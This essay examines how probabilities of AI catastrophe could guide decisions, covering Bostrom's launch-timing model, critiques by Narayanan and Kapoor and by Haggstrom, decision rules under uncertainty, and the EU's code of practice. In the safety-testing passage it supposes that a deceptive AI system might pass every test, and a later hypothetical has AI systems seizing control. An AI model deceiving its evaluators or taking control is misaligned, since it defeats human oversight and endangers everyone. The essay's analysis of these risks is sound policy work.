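In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when humanity should launch a superintelligence. He works out the answer for seven probabilities of disaster, from 1% to 99%, instead of choosing one. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because everyone alive today will die anyway without a medical breakthrough.

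He considers only people who are already alive, who have on average about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. This is a break-even probability for a gamble, so people should accept the gamble if the risk is below it.

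The 97% depends on an assumption about how much longer people would live, and on valuing a year of life in the 30th century as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who value each year about 3% less than the one before. The table shows the highest acceptable risk for each combination of these assumptions, calculated with his formulas.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | All years count equally | Later years count 3% less each year |
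|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |

Estimates between 0.4% and 25% are below three of these four limits. So in Bostrom's model, whether the risk is 1% or 20% often matters less than how much medicine would improve and how patient people are.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes their work cuts the risk by a fixed fraction every year, while about 2.5% of the people now alive die each year. Some of the best launch dates from his online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are below.

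| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at once | at once | at once | at once |
| 10% | at once | in 8 months | in 9.4 years | in 15.5 years |
| 50% | in 7 months | in 2.6 years | in 3.9 years | in 4.8 years |
| None, and later years count 3% less | at once | at once | never | never |

Knowing that the risk is exactly 50% would not be enough to decide what to do. The right choice could be to go ahead at once, in four years, in nine years or never, depending on how fast safety research progresses and how much distant years are valued. Long waits are best when research moves at a medium speed. When it is fast, a short wait is enough, and when it is extremely slow, waiting achieves little.

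Bostrom also replaces the fixed date with a plan that depends on safety tests. He gives equal weight to his seven levels of risk, which average 50%, and assumes that a system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. If its risk didn't change between tests, one pass would lower the estimate from 50% to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. The arbitrary starting point would therefore soon matter less. But this result depends on likelihoods that Bostrom stipulated. Nobody knows how often a dangerous system would fail a real test, and a deceptive one might pass every test.

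He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might move to less careful countries, or governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause. If pressed for a practical conclusion, he would move quickly until the technology exists and then be ready to pause briefly before using it fully, because researchers can learn most about safety when they have the real system to study.

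The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes the choice to count only people alive today. He cares about future generations, and he thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. That objection would apply at any value of x in Bostrom's formula.

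Counting future people can change the limit drastically. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that on that view even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thought selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. A reader who finds 97% absurd may therefore be objecting to Bostrom's ethics rather than to any estimate of the danger.

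### Whether governments may act on these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but they object to governments using them. If they published odds for the Kentucky Derby, they wouldn't have to explain the odds, because anyone could ignore them. They think a government does have to explain itself to its citizens. In their view, a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a law against releasing AI models openly, which would make some people and companies give up a benefit to prevent a danger they may not believe in.

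A break-even calculation answers part of this objection. A minister can explain that a cheap measure is worthwhile at any risk above 0.05% and invite citizens who think the risk is lower to explain why. But Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published estimates as guesses that may be far too high, so the minister would need an argument that doesn't rely on how many forecasters put the risk above that level.

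Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They explain in a footnote that this is why they discuss only reasons estimates might be too high, and not reasons they might be too low. But they also write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (the risk of an existential catastrophe). One commenter at AI Snake Oil asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable. A burden of proof can determine what a government does when nobody knows the answer, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low or that restrictions would raise it.

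When Narayanan and Kapoor reposted the essay in 2026 on their blog AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They were addressing the people who receive the numbers, especially policymakers, and weren't asking forecasters to stop. They object to estimates of existential risk, not to forecasts in general. Narayanan advises the LEAP panel and considers its work extremely valuable.

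People who defend such estimates reply that numbers make forecasters accountable. In December 2021, *Foreign Policy* wrote that Russia probably wouldn't attack Ukraine, and in late January President Biden called an invasion "a distinct possibility". These phrases make it hard to tell how much the danger had grown. Over the same period, Metaculus forecasters moved from 34% to 45%, then jumped to 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. A similar public record of AI forecasts also shows who keeps being surprised by AI progress.

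Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasters can show skill in predicting AI milestones, if the question means what people think it means. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The two agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science, which they thought was too weak a definition to matter much for policy.

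### Pascal's wager

In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if his existence is unlikely, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in arguments that count all the people who might ever live. Haggstrom quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom wrote that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That implies at least 10^16 future lives. With so many lives at stake, almost any precaution costs little by comparison, so its break-even probability is close to zero. A government that accepted this reasoning would have to take expensive precautions against dangers that are almost certainly imaginary.

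Another commenter at AI Snake Oil replied that Yudkowsky doesn't rely on tiny probabilities, because he thinks disaster is very likely. The commenter disagreed with that estimate but added that small probabilities can still deserve attention, since nobody would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance that a critical part of a nuclear power plant will break.

Expected deaths can be large even without counting future generations. A 1% risk to the 8 billion people alive today means 80 million expected deaths, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this could seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. A one in a million risk means 8,000 expected deaths. Governments routinely spend money on dangers of that size, but they don't halt an industry for them. The case for drastic measures therefore depends on whether the risk is closer to 1% or to one in a million, and Narayanan and Kapoor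 think nobody can establish which.

Huge stakes don't always favour caution either. A permanent ban could leave humanity without a technology that would have protected it from other dangers, or create a world government that nobody could remove. The 10^16 future lives would then be at risk with or without a ban. Someone who cares only about those lives would have to judge whether the ban makes a permanent disaster more or less likely, and multiplying by 10^16 doesn't help with that.

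### 30% or 70%

Some people who think the danger from AI is grave still call p(doom) a dumb meme. They complain that it sounds exact but is vague. One person may expect AI to kill 99.999% of humanity and still report a p(doom) of about zero, because some people would survive. They also find it fatalistic. Someone who says "5%" because they expect humanity to slow down in time may give the impression that slowing down is unnecessary.

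Shapira, who asks the guests on his show for their p(doom), agrees that arguing over 30% versus 70% would waste time if everyone accepted that the figure was between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark gave a figure above 90% and Ball gave one below 0.1%. Shapira thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy.

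Whether 30% and 70% call for different actions depends on the options. Suppose a government can leave AI alone, require safety tests and licences, or join a worldwide ban. In one future, AI systems will seize control unless stopped. In the other, the systems are obedient, and enforcing a ban will start a war as bad as a takeover. The table gives invented average losses, where 100 means a complete disaster.

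| Option | If AI is dangerous | If AI is obedient |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 100 | 0 |
| Tests and licences | 60 | 5 |
| Worldwide ban | 10 | 100 |

If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected losses are 100p with no restrictions, 5 + 55p with tests and 100 − 90p with a ban. No restrictions is the best choice below 11%, tests are best from 11% to 66%, and a ban is best above 66%. People who estimate p at 30% and 70% should choose differently, while people at 15% and 60% should make the same choice. But if better tests cut the loss in the dangerous future from 60 to 30, tests would be best from 7% to 83%, and people at 30% and 70% would both choose them.

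### Choosing without a probability

Some decision rules don't require an exact probability. The oldest is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, the worst figures are 100, 60 and 100, so the government would choose tests. But the 60 is an average over cases where the tests work and cases where they fail, and if they fail, the government loses everything. The worst outcome is therefore a complete disaster under every option, and maximin gives no reason to prefer one. If a war were slightly less bad than a takeover, maximin would favour the ban, even if there were only a one in a billion chance that AI is dangerous.

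A milder version compares each option's worst expected loss over a range of probabilities. For the range from 0.4% to 25%, the worst expected loss is 25 without restrictions, about 19 with tests and nearly 100 with a ban, so the government should choose tests. If the range ended at 10%, the worst expected loss would be 10 without restrictions and 10.5 with tests, so the government should impose no restrictions. The choice therefore depends on the highest probability the government considers credible, which matters as much as a single best guess would have.

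Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available in each future, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. If AI is dangerous, leaving it alone does 90 worse than a ban. If AI is obedient, a ban does 100 worse than leaving it alone. Tests do 50 worse than the best option in the dangerous future and 5 worse in the obedient one, so the rule chooses tests, whose largest regret is 50. Without tests, it would choose leaving AI alone, since 90 is less than 100. That narrow margin depends on the guess that a successful ban would lead to a loss of 10.

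Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then looking for the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine a method that RAND, an American policy institute, built around this idea. They describe a climate study that compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology and a combination of both. The researchers simulated 1,611 plausible futures, checked how far each policy fell short of the best one in each future, and searched for futures that would overturn their conclusions. They found that the combination did better in a wide range of conditions.

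When this rule is applied to the table, the choice depends on how large an expected loss the government will accept. If it will accept up to 15, leaving AI alone is acceptable for any p up to 15% and tests for any p up to 18%, so tests are the more robust choice. If it will accept only 8, the limits are 8% for leaving AI alone and 5% for tests, so leaving AI alone is more robust. The choice changes when the largest acceptable loss is about 11.

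"Widest" is also ambiguous, because the width of a range of probabilities depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose one policy is good enough if the risk is below 5% and another if it is above 5%, and the evidence allows anything from 0.4% to 25%. The second policy covers 81% of the range in percentage points, but the first covers 61% of it on a logarithmic scale, so choosing a scale is in effect choosing a prior.

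Mogensen and Thorstad worry about this. They suggest, as a possible defence, that the probabilities in a range needn't be rival candidates for one correct value, so a measure of how many of them support a policy isn't itself a probability. They are not sure that readers will accept this defence. It also fails if analysts count possible futures instead of probabilities, since exactly one of those futures will happen.

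They have a better argument for asking which policy is good enough instead of which is best. In their example, 60% of voters prefer the combined climate policy and 40% prefer the tax alone. If someone adds a second combined policy, the 60% may split evenly between the two, and the tax wins with 40%. If voters can approve every policy they find acceptable, the tax no longer wins because of the split. The same method can be applied to a committee of probabilities, each a different estimate of the risk, by counting how many of them make each policy acceptable.

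The RAND method may help most by suggesting new options before anyone applies a rule. In the flood wall example in BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, analysts use the simulations to think of new wall designs and then start again. In the table, too, adding tests and licences to the list of options cuts the lowest expected loss from 30 to 21.5 if the risk is 30%. Masrani made the same point when he complained that Bayesians choose from a fixed list of options.

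Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk from AI is negligible. Such policies have a break-even probability of zero. Practising how to restore hospitals, banks and power stations after a cyberattack may be one such policy, since criminals already attack them. The practice would also help after an attempted takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki include preparations for recovery among their safeguards, and warn that blocking one route to disaster may leave others open.

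These policies are easy to defend, but they may not be enough. A free measure that cuts the risk by 2% is worth having at any probability, but it would lower a 25% risk only to 24.5%. This is why the commenter who criticised Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence asked for policies that would also help if the risk is high.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union already asks some AI companies for risk estimates but doesn't require them to be numerical. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter is for companies with the most advanced models, and the people who led the drafting expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies.

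Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must estimate "the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The estimate can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a percentage, a score from 1 to 5 and a word such as "low" could all qualify.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires companies to define and justify risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. If a risk isn't acceptable, they must add safeguards and assess it again. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution and draw on surveys and forecasts, but they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. The code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that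 can't be fully assessed with current data.

This partly does what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, since companies have to give reasons as well as estimates. But two companies could both report a "low" probability of losing control of a model when one means 0.1% and the other means 6%. If a safeguard has a break-even probability of 5%, only the second company should adopt it, and a regulator who sees only "low" can't tell which company that is.
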